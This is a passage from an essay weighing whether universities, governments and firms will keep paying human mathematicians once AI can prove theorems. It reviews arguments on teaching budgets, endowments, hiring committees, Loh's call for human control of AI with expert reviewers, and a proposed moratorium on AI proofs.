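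Collas (2026) writes that the journey towards shared understanding "has never had a price our institution knew how to pay". Leykekhman thinks governments and universities will soon ask what pure mathematicians produce. He doesn't believe the usual answer, that the 1% of pure research that proves useful will pay for the rest. He sees no danger for applied mathematics, where every solved problem leads to a more realistic and more difficult one.

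Organisations that face consequences for mistakes are the most likely to pay for human mathematicians. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for the Netherlands, argues that people must make the modelling choices behind work such as cryptography and vaccine statistics, because society has ways to hold people accountable but no way to hold AI accountable. This is a good reason to employ some mathematicians, but a bank or a medicines regulator needs only enough of them to take responsibility for its decisions. That is probably far fewer than it would need to do all the work, and it has little need for expertise in the Riemann hypothesis.

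Universities already pay people to understand mathematics, but as part of jobs that include teaching. Teaching budgets are therefore the main support for human understanding of mathematics, and the case for steady demand depends on how long those budgets last.

### Teaching, culture and new ways to hire

Etingof and Gerovitch make the fullest case for continued demand. They describe mathematics as a search for truth, a part of human culture, a source of tools and a way to train minds, and they think AI leaves a role for people in all four. Even if AI did all the research, people would have to decide which questions matter to them. Universities still teach in person, although students have had excellent free lectures online for years. Some mathematics posts depend on endowments that universities generally can't spend on anything else. Mathematicians who leave academia have done well in other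 jobs.

Of these reasons, endowments are the strongest, but they protect existing posts without creating new ones. In-person teaching has survived cheaper alternatives so far, and Brune and van Erven report that students suffered when they had to study alone during the pandemic. Students could therefore keep attending lectures even if Borretti is right that AI will teach better than people. Good prospects outside academia are the weakest reason, because companies exposed to AI have cut back on hiring beginners, and mathematicians straight out of a doctorate would count as beginners.

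In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Mark Braverman (2026) argues that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking what will happen to it. AI could well become better than people at predicting which questions will be fruitful, but it can't be better at knowing what people care about, because people decide that for themselves. This argument supports a role for mathematicians but doesn't show that the role is large. A few hundred people could decide what mathematics the world wants, and a funder might prefer to make that decision itself.

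If universities will pay for understanding and teaching, their committees have to hire for them, as Etingof and Gerovitch propose. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) predicts that committees will expect a mathematician to have contributed to human understanding and to communicate very well, including about mathematics created by AI. It jokingly calls this prediction the Hiring Value Theorem and defends it by asking why a committee would hire someone who hadn't contributed to understanding. One possible reason is that a university short of money might want only a cheap and competent teacher.

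The same dialogue offers a better reason to keep hiring. It estimates that a person usually needs three to five years of hard work to absorb a deep piece of mathematics for the first time. A university that stopped training people in a subject could not restart quickly, and if enough universities stopped, nobody would be left to do the training. A government might reasonably pay to maintain that ability even if it had no immediate use for it.

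### Loh and the need for human control

In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, responds to objections from Cowen and another economist, Joshua Gans, who called the mathematicians' protest a reaction to "a loss of control from incumbents". Loh answers that mathematicians should base their case on everybody's interests, and he proposes that every field adopt the axiom that humans should help humanity flourish. He then observes that no species has ever been far more capable than another and still let the weaker one decide its future.

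He concludes from this that people have to stay in charge of AI in every industry, with an expert at each point of control. AI would then create more jobs than there are people to fill them, and the shortage would force AI's advance to slow.

Loh's worry is reasonable, and AI companies already employ mathematicians on safety, including Jacob Tsimerman, the best-known. But the size of any shortage of reviewers depends on how much of AI's work people must inspect. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions a day and one person can review 200. Reviewing every decision takes 5,000 people, while reviewing one in a hundred takes 50. If the number of decisions grew tenfold, a company could keep its 50 reviewers by checking one in a thousand. The firms in Borretti's argument would do that, because each reviewer costs money that a rival could save.

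Loh's forecast therefore depends on a law, or an agreement that binds every competitor, so it is closer to a proposal than a prediction. If governments required human control, demand for technically trained people could be very large. But most of the jobs would be in running power stations, banks and software, where mathematicians would have to learn a new trade and compete with engineers who already know it.

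### Mathematicians who refuse to use AI

Some mathematicians want to keep AI out of mathematics altogether. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an essay by tasmin, calls for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems until mathematicians agree on what to do. It treats the moratorium as a cooperation problem, since anyone who observes it loses out to those who don't.

That diagnosis is right, but the problem it describes is also the main obstacle to a moratorium. Many of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey use AI reluctantly, so they might welcome a rule that applied to everyone. But the moratorium would have to bind OpenAI and Anthropic too, and they found most of the famous proofs. Etingof and Gerovitch respect colleagues who choose not to use AI, but they write that "there is no button to opt out" and doubt that mathematicians can slow the change much.

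A university could protect such people on a smaller scale by reserving some posts for mathematicians who work without AI. Chess tournaments already ban engines during games, and wouldn't be worth watching otherwise. A ban would be harder to enforce in mathematics, because a proof can take months and much of the work happens at home. A committee could use long oral examinations to test whether a candidate understands the work, but they can't show that she never used AI.

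Reserved posts would also add no jobs unless somebody funded them separately. If a department with ten posts set aside two, eight would be left for everyone else. The best reason to pay extra for them is insurance, since a country might want some people who can still do and check mathematics when the models are wrong or unavailable. The holders would only need to keep up that skill and could use AI in the rest of their work. A rule against using it would make them less useful as colleagues.
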